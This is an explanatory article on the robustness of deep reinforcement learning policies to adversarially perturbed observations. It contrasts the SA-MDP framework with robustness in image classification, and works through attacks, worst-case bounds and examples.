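# Robustness of learned policies when their observations are perturbed, and how it differs from robustness in classification

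## Policies, observations and adversarial examples

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on its observations. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network trained by trial and error using numerical rewards. Its observations are numbers from a source such as a camera, a joint sensor or a game screen, and it has no other information about the world. Those numbers can be wrong because a sensor drifts, the lighting changes after training, or somebody tampers with the signal. The policy may then choose an action suited to a different situation. Research on robustness to perturbed observations studies how much reward an agent loses because of such errors and how to limit the loss.

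Researchers studying policy robustness took their attacks, their first defences and much of their vocabulary from work on image classifiers, which are networks that assign a label such as "cat" to a picture. It is still an open question how well these suit a machine that acts.

### Acting for reward

The usual model of the task is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the environment is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ and returns a reward r, a single number. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward, p(s′, r | s, a), depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a condition on the state, which must include everything about the past that still matters for the future.

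A robot is in a corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. An open stairwell is to the left of cell 1, and a charger is to the right of cell 3. The robot can step left or right. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the charger, −10 for falling down the stairs, and 0 for any other step. Reaching the charger or falling ends the episode, which is one complete run of the task. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the obvious policy here is to always step right.

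The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 applied once for each step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts in cell 1 and keeps going right collects 0, 0 and then 10, so its return is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in s and follows the policy from then on. For the policy that always steps right, the corridor gives these numbers:

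| Cell | V | Q(right) | Q(left) | Action gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | −10 | 18.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 7.29 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 |

The action gap is the difference in Q between the best action and another action. A wrong step in cell 2 or 3 wastes a little time, while a wrong step in cell 1 ends in the stairwell.

The Bellman equation ties the values of neighbouring states together:

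V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γV(s′)]

where the inner sum runs over all next states and rewards. The value of a state equals the reward the agent expects on the next step plus the discounted value of wherever it expects to land. In the corridor, V(2) = 0 + 0.9 × V(3) = 9. Many learning algorithms depend on this relation, because it lets them correct the estimate for one state from the estimate for the next.

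The experiments often use two algorithms, the deep Q-network (DQN) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). A DQN, the method of *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), estimates Q for every available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), trains a stochastic policy by raising the probability of actions that did better than expected. It also removes the incentive to change those probabilities much in any one update.

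So far the robot has known which cell it is in. A real robot has only a reading from a position sensor. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) separates this observation from the state. The policy receives only the observation, while the environment moves on from the true state. If the sensor reads 3 while the robot stands in cell 1, the policy chooses the action it would choose in cell 3, and the environment applies that action from cell 1. The state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP) formalizes the case where the observation is falsified. The survey adds that a false observation affects the episode only if it changes the policy's decision, and contrasts this with altered dynamics, such as a slippery floor, where the same action leads somewhere else.

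### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model go wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the common formal definition, in which an altered input x′ is adversarial if it lies within a distance ε of a natural input x and the model misclassifies it. For images, the distance is usually the largest change to any single pixel value, known as the ℓ∞ norm. The permitted images fill a small box around x, called the epsilon ball. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the customary ε is 8/255, so each 8-bit colour value may change by at most 8 levels out of 255.

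*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model, whose output is the weighted sum w·x, to explain why small perturbations can change a model's output so much. If every input shifts by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the output increases by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute value of the weights. The change in the output therefore grows with n, even though no input changes by more than ε. With 10,000 inputs, m = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the output increases by 10.

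Neural networks are not linear, but over short distances many of them come close, and the same trick works. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes how the loss L, a number that grows as the answer gets worse, depends on each pixel, and then takes one step of full size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here θ denotes the network's weights and y the correct label. One of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with an average confidence of 97.6%, when ε was 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

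Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with many smaller ones and, whenever a step leaves the epsilon ball, moves the image back to the nearest point inside it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that no gradient-based attack would find points with much higher loss than PGD does. Rare, isolated points with much higher loss could still exist.

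The same work put attack and defence into one formula:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is adversarial training, which replaces the training images at each step with attacked versions and teaches the network the original labels. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained networks this way with FGSM, cutting the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The strength of the attack used in training matters a good deal. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against FGSM at larger budgets had no resistance to PGD. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained against PGD, correctly classified 87.3% of clean images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images.

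That 45.8% is a robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each one within the budget. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects robust accuracies for 98 CIFAR-10 models from 2018 to 2024, all measured with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The mean is 53.4%. The most robust model reaches 75.28%, and its clean accuracy is 93.6%, 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary classifier. According to *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), accuracy under a fixed attack is a surrogate for the true worst case and is informative only if the attack would find damaging inputs where they exist.

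Robust accuracy also rests on three assumptions, and the training formula above contains all of them.

In classification, the expectation is over independent pairs of image and label from a fixed distribution, so the classifier's answer to one image does not affect which image comes next.

In classification, each input x has a fixed correct label y. The attacker changes x and keeps y the same, on the assumption that no change within the budget alters the correct label, for example from cat to dog. This is only approximately true, even for photographs. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes work that puts the ceiling for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images also fool people.

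Every misclassified image lowers the score by the same amount, whatever the mistake was. Carlini and colleagues mention malware detection as an exception, since a defender may care only about malicious files that are classified as harmless. Because robust accuracy is an average, a value of 90% gives no information about the samples that are easiest to attack, according to *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026).

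### Noise, changed scenes and the worst case

Observations go wrong for different reasons, which are easily confused. Random sensor noise does not depend on the policy. In a changed scene, the sensor may be working perfectly, but the camera has shifted or the light is different, so the input no longer resembles the training data. A worst-case perturbation is the one in the permitted set that most harms the particular policy.

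Random noise does by far the least damage of these perturbations for a given size. In the linear example, random signs mostly cancel, so the typical shift grows with the square root of n. With 10,000 inputs of equal weight, it is about 0.1, compared with 10 for the chosen perturbation. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) finds that, for a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs, random noise has to be at least 15 times larger than an adversarial perturbation to do the same damage. Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the analysis to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries do not curve too sharply. Because random noise does so little damage, training on it is a poor defence. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried it, the error on FGSM examples was still 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another.

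Changed scenes are harder to categorize because they often lie far outside any epsilon ball. A rotation, for example, moves nearly every pixel. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* cites experiments in which shifting hue and saturation, with brightness held constant, reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to below 10%. Carlini and colleagues accept that robustness inside the ball does not imply robustness to realistic changes, but they think a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail outside it too.

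Most robots face no attacker, so the argument for worst-case analysis is that it can reveal rare failures. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that fails once in a billion trials with one that never fails. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of telling them apart, whereas a deliberate search for failures might do so quickly. If a strong adversary cannot make the system fail with any perturbation in a given set, random noise from that set is very unlikely to.

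Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, compared random testing of trained agents with a guided search for failures. They trained a network on the failures of earlier, weaker versions of an agent to predict which starting conditions were dangerous, then tested the finished agent on those first. For a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing, random testing needed a median of 110,000 episodes to find one fall, and the guided search needed 33. In a driving simulator the medians were 1,000 and 5. The search changed the starting pose or the shape of the track and left the observations alone, but the same statistical problem arises when observations are perturbed. A worst-case search does not by itself give a failure rate. To estimate one, Uesato and colleagues had to reweight their results by how often each starting condition would come up in normal use, and such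 probabilities are seldom available for a perturbation of 7,000 pixels.

### The first attacks on Atari policies

In January 2017, Behzadan and Munir showed in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* that adversarial examples work on DQN, and used them to steer what an agent learned while it was training on Pong. Soon afterwards, in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked policies that had finished training.

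They used four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and three learning algorithms: DQN, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, explicitly limits how far each update may move a stochastic policy. A3C runs many learners in parallel and trains a stochastic policy alongside an estimate of V. Each policy's input was the last four frames of the game, in greyscale at 84 by 84 pixels. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random initialisations, kept at most three of the best, and averaged the return over ten episodes.

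FGSM needs a correct label, which a video game does not provide. Huang and colleagues therefore assumed that the policy already played well, treated its preferred action as the correct label, and perturbed each input to make that action less likely. DQN outputs only the action it rates best, and a tiny change to the input almost never changes that action, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. For the attack, they converted DQN's Q estimates into probabilities that vary smoothly with the input.

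In many cases, a perturbation budget of ε = 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, cut the return by half or more. One level of an 8-bit image is about 0.004, so the altered frame becomes identical to the original when saved as an ordinary image. An attacker could therefore make such a change only by directly altering the numbers fed to the network. Perturbations that were allowed to change a few pixels by a large amount reduced the return even more for the same ε. In one Pong frame, the best perturbation of this type added a fake ball below the real one.

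All three algorithms produced vulnerable policies. DQN's were the most susceptible, especially to small changes spread over the whole image in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. This ranking is only suggestive, because each group had at most three policies, and Seaquest with A3C had only one. Attacks also transferred between policies that had learned the same game, meaning that perturbations computed on one policy lowered the return of another. The drop was smaller when a different algorithm had trained the second policy, but it was still significant in most games.

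These numbers probably understate the weakness, because FGSM is a one-step attack that the team picked because it takes little computation. The attack also relied on the three assumptions behind robust accuracy in classification, all of which fail for an agent. It treated each input separately, took the policy's usual action as the fixed correct label, and gave no extra weight to moments when a mistake would be especially harmful.

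## A formal model of acting on false observations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, proposed the SA-MDP as a model that fits an agent better than the classification formula does. It adds two things to an ordinary MDP. The perturbation set B(s) contains every observation that the agent might receive when the true state is s, and an adversary ν picks one of them, ν(s). The policy acts on ν(s), but the reward and the next state still depend on s:

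a ∼ π(· | ν(s)), then s′ ∼ p(· | s, a), with reward R(s, a, s′)

In the experiments, B(s) is an epsilon ball around s, like the one used for images. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) also allows a ball measured by Euclidean distance. B(s) must be limited because an adversary that could show anything at any time would make the observations worthless. Formally, each false observation is another state of the same environment, although a perturbed video frame may be one that the game could never display.

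The adversary knows the true state and the policy, and it chooses each perturbation by a fixed rule that depends only on the current state. Attacks such as FGSM fit this description once training is over, because a frozen network always gives the same perturbation for the same frame. For a robot that nobody is attacking, ν stands for the worst measurement error its sensor could make.

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) describes the attacked agent as an unattacked agent with a different policy, which takes action a in state s with probability π(a | ν(s)). So in state s the adversary can only make the agent act as its original policy would for some observation in B(s). The corridor robot that always steps right is immune, even if the adversary can make its sensor report any cell, because its policy takes the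 same action for every observation.

### The objective beside the classification loss

Robust classification and the SA-MDP both set a trainer against an adversary:

Classification: min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

SA-MDP: max over π of min over ν of E [ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ], with ν(s) in B(s) for every s

| | Classification | SA-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| The average runs over | Image and label pairs from a fixed distribution | Episodes, whose states depend on π and ν |
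| Perturbation set | S, the same box around every image | B(s), which may vary with the state |
| Adversary's choice | A separate δ for each image | One rule ν for all states |
| Cost of a mistake | Loss against a fixed label y | Reward lost now and later, given the true state |
| Trainer's choice | Network weights θ | Policy π |

In the classification formula, the maximum is inside the average because each image can be attacked separately. In the SA-MDP, a perturbation at one step changes which states come up later, so the minimum is outside the average. The SA-MDP also has no label y specifying the right action in a state, and the only measure of an action is the reward that follows from it.

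Robust accuracy is a special case of worst-case return. Suppose every episode lasts one step and the reward is 1 for the correct label and 0 otherwise. A deterministic policy then has a worst-case return of 1 from s only if it gives the correct label for every observation in B(s). Its robust accuracy is the average of this worst-case return over starting states.

### The worst adversary for a fixed policy

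Write V̲(s) for the value of a fixed policy π in state s under its worst adversary. Zhang and colleagues proved that these values satisfy a Bellman equation:

V̲(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV̲(s′)]

It differs from the ordinary equation in only two places. It has a minimum at the front, and the policy receives the false observation ŝ, while p and R still depend on the true state s.

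In a small environment, the equation can also be solved by iteration, starting from any guess for V̲. Each pass evaluates the right-hand side for every state under every permitted observation, keeps the lowest result for each state, and uses those values in the next pass. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge to a unique answer. With γ = 0.99, 69 passes are enough to halve the error.

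The method works because the adversary's problem is an ordinary MDP in which the agent is part of the environment. The adversary's action is the observation ŝ it shows the agent, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Showing ŝ in state s leads to s′ with probability Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a). A large penalty for showing anything outside B(s) enforces the limit. Standard results for finite MDPs then imply that some deterministic, memoryless adversary is the worst for the agent from every starting state.

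A stack of video frames has too many permitted perturbations to try one by one, but the adversary's problem is an MDP, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train a second network to solve it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, did this for simulated robots. Their adversary learned by interacting with the agent, without access to its weights or gradients. Training may not find the worst adversary, so the agent's return against a learned one is only an upper bound on its worst-case return.

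An attack that changes the agent's action at every step can also miss the worst case. Qiaoben and colleagues put Huang and colleagues' attack in this group and give a counterexample on a small grid, where one final square gives a reward of +1 and another gives −1. The best and worst routes both pass through a square from which the agent has to move right. The worst adversary leaves the agent's observation at that square unchanged, while an adversary that always pushes the agent away from its preferred action diverts it there and keeps it from reaching the −1.

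None of this depends on neural networks. The 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues gives an example of an agent moving on a grid with traps. The agent stores its policy in a table, so it has no approximation errors. Without an adversary, it reaches the target. If an adversary can report a neighbouring square instead of the true one, the agent repeatedly walks into a trap and never reaches the target. A more robust network would not help, because the weakness is in the policy itself.

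Finding the agent's best defence is much harder than finding the best attack on a fixed policy. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an attacker can compute the best attack in time polynomial in the sizes of the environment and the policy. If the attacker can falsify observations, however, finding even an approximately best defence is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. The problem is hard because the agent cannot see the true state, and it stays hard even if the agent knows exactly which attack it faces. If the agent sees the true state and the attacker cannot falsify observations, computing the best defence against a purely hostile attacker takes polynomial time.

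### Three states and no best policy

Zhang and colleagues use a three-state example to show how much the SA-MDP differs from ordinary decision problems. Action A1 stays in the current state, and A2 moves to the next state in the cycle S1 → S2 → S3 → S1. The agent receives a reward of 1 for taking A2 in S1 or A1 in S2 or S3, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, an agent that receives 1 at every step has a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The adversary may show the agent any state as any other.

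Without an adversary, the optimal policy takes A2 in S1 and A1 in the other two states, which gives a return of 100 from any state. The table gives returns under the worst adversary. The first four rows are Zhang and colleagues' values, and the last two follow from the same equations.

| Policy | From S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 in S1, A1 in S2 and S3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always A1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
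| Always A2 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| A1 with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A1 with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| A1 with probability 0.99 | 42.8 | 85.1 | 71.1 |

The normally optimal policy gets no reward under this adversary. In S1 the adversary shows S2, so the agent stays, which gives no reward there. In S2 and S3 the adversary shows S1, so the agent leaves when it should have stayed. The same thing happens to any deterministic policy that uses both actions, because the adversary can always induce the action that gives no reward. Of the eight deterministic policies, only "always A1" and "always A2" avoid this. An agent that always takes A2 cycles through the states and gets a reward every third step.

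In an ordinary MDP, for every randomised policy there is a deterministic policy that does at least as well from every state. Here, no deterministic policy has a return above 33.7 from S1, while choosing actions by a fair coin toss gives a return of 50 from every state. The coin-toss policy ignores its observations, so false ones cannot lower its return, and it still picks the rewarded action half the time. Choosing A1 with probability 0.9 raises the return above 60 from all three states, because staying is rewarded in two of them and the agent still leaves S1 after ten steps on average.

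Raising the probability of A1 further, to 0.99, helps an agent that starts in S2 and hurts one that starts in S1. Because of this trade-off, no optimal robust policy exists here. Such a policy would have to do at least as well as every other policy from every state. To match the 100 that "always A1" earns from S2 and S3, it would always have to take A1 in those states. Since the adversary can show any of the three states in S2, the policy would have to take A1 for all three observations. But then it would never leave S1 and would earn 0 from there, while a coin toss earns 50.

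Every ordinary finite MDP has a policy that is best from every starting state. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calls such a policy uniformly optimal. An agent that sees the true state can change its action in S1 without changing its action in S2. When both states can produce the same observation, the agent must respond to that observation in the same way in either state. Zhang and colleagues' example is extreme because any state can be observed as any other, but the conflict can arise from a single observation shared by two states that need different actions.

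One way to get a definite answer is to fix the probabilities of the starting states and maximise the average return. If the three states are equally likely, "always A1" has the highest average in the table, 66.7, although a third of its episodes have a return of zero. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) proves that no policy with memory is best from every state in this example either, but that a best one exists for any fixed starting distribution.

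### A bound on the lost return

Zhang and colleagues proved a limit on how much a given policy can lose, even when there is no best policy. The limit depends on how much a permitted perturbation can change the probabilities of the agent's actions. They measure this change by total variation distance, D_TV, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. Suppose a robot can only step left or right. If it steps right with probability 0.9 on the true observation and 0.8 on a false one, the distance is 0.1.

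For every state s,

V(s) − V̲(s) ≤ α · D

where D is the largest value of D_TV(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)) over all states s and all ŝ in B(s), and

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max |R|

The proof treats the attacked agent as following a second policy, π(· | ν(s)), and applies an existing theorem that bounds the difference in value between two policies. If the policy gives the same action probabilities for every permitted observation, D is 0 and the attack does not lower the agent's value, as with the coin-tosser above.

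For larger changes, the bound soon becomes useless. With γ = 0.99, γ/(1 − γ)² is 9,900, so α is about 19,800 times the largest reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return lies between 0 and 100, and no policy can lose more than 100. The bound reaches 100 when D is about 0.005, so the theorem gives no information once a perturbation can change the probability of an action by more than about half a percentage point.

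The published proof also omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from one of its terms. When rewards can be positive or negative, the constant should be 2/(1 − γ)² times the largest absolute reward. At γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 20,000 instead of 19,802, so the practical conclusion is the same.

Some of the looseness is unavoidable, because D measures how often the agent's behaviour changes, not how much reward it loses as a result. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on a ledge, and perturbations raise its probability of stepping off from 0 to 0.005 per step. If stepping off ends the episode with no further reward, the robot's return falls from 100 to 66.6. If it only forfeits the reward for that step, the return falls to 99.5. D is 0.005 in both cases, so the theorem's bound on the loss is 99 in both, which is about three times the actual loss in the first case and about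 200 times the actual loss in the second.

A DQN always takes the action it rates highest, so D can only be 0 or 1. D is 0 if no permitted perturbation changes any action, and the agent then loses nothing. Otherwise D is 1, and the bound is far above any possible loss. Zhang and colleagues mainly use the theorem as a reason to penalise changes in the action distribution during training. For DQN, their penalty treats the action the agent normally prefers as a correct label, which turns the problem back into classification.

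### How the model differs from its neighbours

Several other models describe an agent for which something goes wrong, and papers often call all of them "robust" or "adversarial" reinforcement learning.

| Model | What the agent observes | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SA-MDP | A false state, the worst in B(s) for this policy | Only the observation |
| Partially observable MDP | A signal with fixed probabilities | Only the observation |
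| Robust MDP | The true state | The transition probabilities |
| Action perturbation | The true state | A different action takes effect |
| Adversarial opponent | The true state | Another player acts against the agent |

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) includes an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation after a given action and next state. An agent that knows this function can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each true state from its past observations and actions. An SA-MDP has no fixed observation function for the agent to know, because the worst ν depends on the policy, so retraining the agent changes the noise it has to expect. If the adversary keeps ν fixed, however, the agent faces a POMDP, as Zhang and colleagues proved in 2021.

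A real sensor's errors may fall somewhere between fixed noise and the choices of an unrestricted adversary. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) compute how far the real observation probabilities can deviate from an assumed observation function before a policy's value drops below a chosen threshold. The deviation can stay the same at every step, as with a sensor that has lost its calibration, or it can depend on the history, as with an adversary that exploits the policy's memory. The history-dependent case is easier to analyse, even though it gives the adversary more flexibility. Their algorithm takes polynomial time in that case and up to exponential time when the deviation must stay the same.

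In a robust MDP, the agent sees the true state, but the transition probabilities p are uncertain and take their worst values within some set. This suits errors about the world itself, such as a wrong value for a robot's mass. The usual assumption, called rectangularity, is that the worst case in one state is independent of the worst case in another. Grand-Clément shows that, under this assumption, some policies are optimal from every starting state and adapted versions of the classical algorithms can compute them. This guarantee fails in an SA-MDP. The adversary can still choose separately in each state, but the agent cannot, because several states may give it the same observation.

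McMahan and colleagues compared attacks on observations, actions and the true state in one task. An agent had 20 steps to cross a 10-by-10 grid from one corner to the opposite one. It earned 1 for each step on the goal square and lost 20 each time it entered lava, and its best policy had a return of 3. The attacker could interfere only in two unguarded regions, at the top right and bottom left. False observations there reduced the return to −100, and replacing the agent's actions reduced it to −160. Moving the agent to other squares reduced it to 0, since the agent left the lava straight away. An attacker who can substitute any action can always do at least as much damage as one who can show any observation, because a false observation can only make the agent take an action that its policy already chooses for some observation.

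The agent's best defence in this grid was to change its route and walk between the two unguarded regions, which still earned 3 under the strongest attack. A classifier has no equivalent defence, because it cannot influence which images it receives.

An adversary can also be another player in the same environment. The 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues contrasts its setting with *Adversarial Policies* by Gleave and colleagues (2020), where reinforcement learning trains an opponent to defeat a fixed victim. The opponent's actions change the true state, but the victim still observes that state correctly. If the opponent then keeps to a fixed strategy, the victim can train against it as in an ordinary MDP. Training against a fixed observation adversary is harder because the agent still cannot see the true state.

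## What counts as a small perturbation, and when it changes the right action

Robust accuracy depends on the assumption that no perturbation within the budget changes an image's correct label. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues tested this assumption on CIFAR-10, at the usual budget of 8/255, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled those images. An image counted as still valid if two of the four raters, or one confident person, gave its original label; 1,902 images passed and 727 failed. In 39% of the failures, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had produced a convincing picture of something else. The rest showed no clear object.

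### The best action in place of a label

A false observation can affect an agent in the same three ways. An agent has no labels, and the closest substitute for a label is the best action in the true state, which is the one with the highest Q⋆(s, a). Q⋆ is the action value under the best policy for an agent that always sees the true state.

Suppose a car is approaching a crossing with a pedestrian, so the best action is to brake. If noise speckles the camera image but the pedestrian is still visible, the observation is usable, because it still implies braking. A policy that drives on has misread the image, and a better network could avoid the error. If the pedestrian is missing from the image, the observation is misleading. It implies driving on, so the car will hit the pedestrian even if the network reads the image perfectly. If glare whites out the frame, the observation is ambiguous, because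 it is consistent with both an empty crossing and an occupied one. The agent then has to weigh a needless stop against a collision.

An agent that knows the perturbation set should also treat the misleading image as ambiguous. If a perturbation can make an occupied crossing look empty, an image of an empty crossing no longer shows that it is safe to continue.

The best action is an imperfect substitute for a label, because Q⋆ is calculated as if the agent will see correctly from then on. In McMahan and colleagues' grid, the best defence was a different route that avoided the places where the attacker could interfere. The threat of false observations later changed the right action in squares where the agent could see correctly.

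### When the ordinary optimal policy is already robust

Zhang and colleagues' three-state example proves that some SA-MDPs have no optimal robust policy. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that such conflicts occur in only a few exceptional states. They proved that without those states, an optimal robust policy exists and is the same as the ordinary optimal policy, so robustness need not reduce clean return. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the argument. In both papers, states are points in a d-dimensional space, the agent has a finite number of actions, and B(s) is an epsilon ball.

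The argument starts from the intrinsic neighbourhood of a state, which is the part of the ball where the best action stays the same:

B⋆(s) = { ŝ in B(s) : argmaxₐ Q⋆(ŝ, a) = argmaxₐ Q⋆(s, a) }

In the terms used above, B⋆(s) contains the usable observations and leaves out the misleading ones.

The next premise is that B⋆(s) is nearly always the whole ball. Suppose that s and some ŝ within ε of it have different best actions. Then the best action changes somewhere on the straight line between them, and at that point either two actions tie for best or an action value jumps. So every exceptional state, meaning one whose ball contains a misleading observation, lies within ε of a tie or a jump. Li and colleagues add that ties hardly ever occur in complex environments and that jumps are rare. They estimate the volume of the exceptional states at roughly ε^d, which is tiny when d is large.

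The theorem then follows. If the adversary can only show observations from B⋆(s), an agent that follows the ordinary optimal policy always takes an action that is best in the true state, so it loses nothing. No other policy can do better, because an attacked agent behaves like an unattacked agent with a different policy, and no policy has a higher value than the ordinary optimal one.

The two papers use the rarity premise differently. The 2024 paper assumes that B⋆(s) equals B(s) for every state. Taken literally, this means that one action must be best everywhere if the state space is connected, because a chain of steps shorter than ε links any two states and the best action cannot change at any step. The 2025 paper drops this assumption and defines the adversary so that it can only choose observations in B⋆(s). Li and colleagues call the result an intrinsic SA-MDP and use the rarity argument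 to claim that it differs negligibly from the original SA-MDP.

This theorem does not contradict the non-existence result, because the two use different perturbation sets. In the three-state example the sets are:

| True state | Best action | Observations allowed by Zhang and colleagues | Intrinsic neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | A2 | S1, S2, S3 | S1 |
| S2 | A1 | S1, S2, S3 | S2, S3 |
| S3 | A1 | S1, S2, S3 | S2, S3 |

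The ordinary optimal policy has a worst-case return of 0 with the full sets. Its return stays at 100 from every state with the intrinsic neighbourhoods, because the adversary can only make the agent confuse S2 with S3, and the right action is the same in both.

Real sensor errors can fall outside the narrower sets. Zhang and colleagues motivate their model with a car that plans its route from GPS readings and drives into a wall because its reported position is slightly off. It crashes because the true and reported positions require different steering. An intrinsic neighbourhood excludes such readings, but a GPS receiver can still produce them because its error does not shrink near a wall. The theorem's usefulness therefore depends on the exceptions being rare.

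### How rare the exceptions are

The estimate of ε to the power d requires the ties to be isolated points. An appendix to the 2024 paper proves the bound for continuous action values and a finite number of ties. But if one action is best in one part of a room and another is best elsewhere, and the values are continuous, every path between the two parts must cross a tie. In two or more dimensions, a path can go around any finite number of points, so the ties must form a boundary between the parts, which is a line on a floor and a surface in three-dimensional space.

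The states within ε of such a boundary fill a layer about 2ε thick, so their volume shrinks in proportion to ε in any number of dimensions. On a square floor one unit wide, with chargers along the left and right walls, the best direction changes along the middle line. With ε = 0.01, the states within ε of that line cover 2% of the floor. If the directions tied at only a single point, the states within ε of it would cover 0.04%. In a ten-dimensional cube, the layer around a flat boundary across the middle still takes up 2% of the volume, while the region around a single point takes up about one part in 10¹⁷. Li and colleagues illustrate a later theorem with an exceptional set of size 2ε, but they draw its state space as a line, and in one dimension the two volumes shrink at the same rate.

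The layer can also be much larger than 2%. Suppose the state has 10,000 coordinates, each between 0 and 1, and the best action depends on whether their average is above 0.5. Shifting every coordinate by 0.01 shifts the average by 0.01. If the coordinates are independent and uniformly distributed, the average has a standard deviation of only 0.003, so a budget of 0.01 can move more than 99.9% of states across the boundary. Real images are nothing like uniform noise, which is a reason to distrust volume as a measure of how rare a set of images is.

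Volume is also a poor guide to how often an agent encounters the exceptions. On a 100-kilometre drive with a GPS error of up to 5 metres, the stretch where the error can hide a motorway exit is about 10 metres long, or 0.01% of the route, but every trip on that route passes through it. An agent that balances a pole by pushing left or right may spend most of its time near the states where the best push changes direction.

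There is a better argument on Li and colleagues' side, which does not need the exceptions to be rare. Near a tie, the wrong action costs little. Suppose no action value changes by more than L per unit of distance. If the agent takes the action that is best for an observation at most ε away, that action's value in the true state is at most 2Lε below the best. Added up over an episode, the ordinary optimal policy loses at most

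2Lε / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, L = 10 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 20. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this is a fifth of the highest possible return. So where values change gradually, the ordinary optimal policy is nearly robust even if it often chooses the wrong action.

Where values jump, L is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. For a robot at the top of a stairwell, the value of stepping forward drops abruptly at the edge. Li and colleagues note that in many tasks the set of states where values jump has zero volume. But the exceptional set also includes every state within ε of a jump, and together these states have positive volume. Mistakes are also often most harmful at the jumps.

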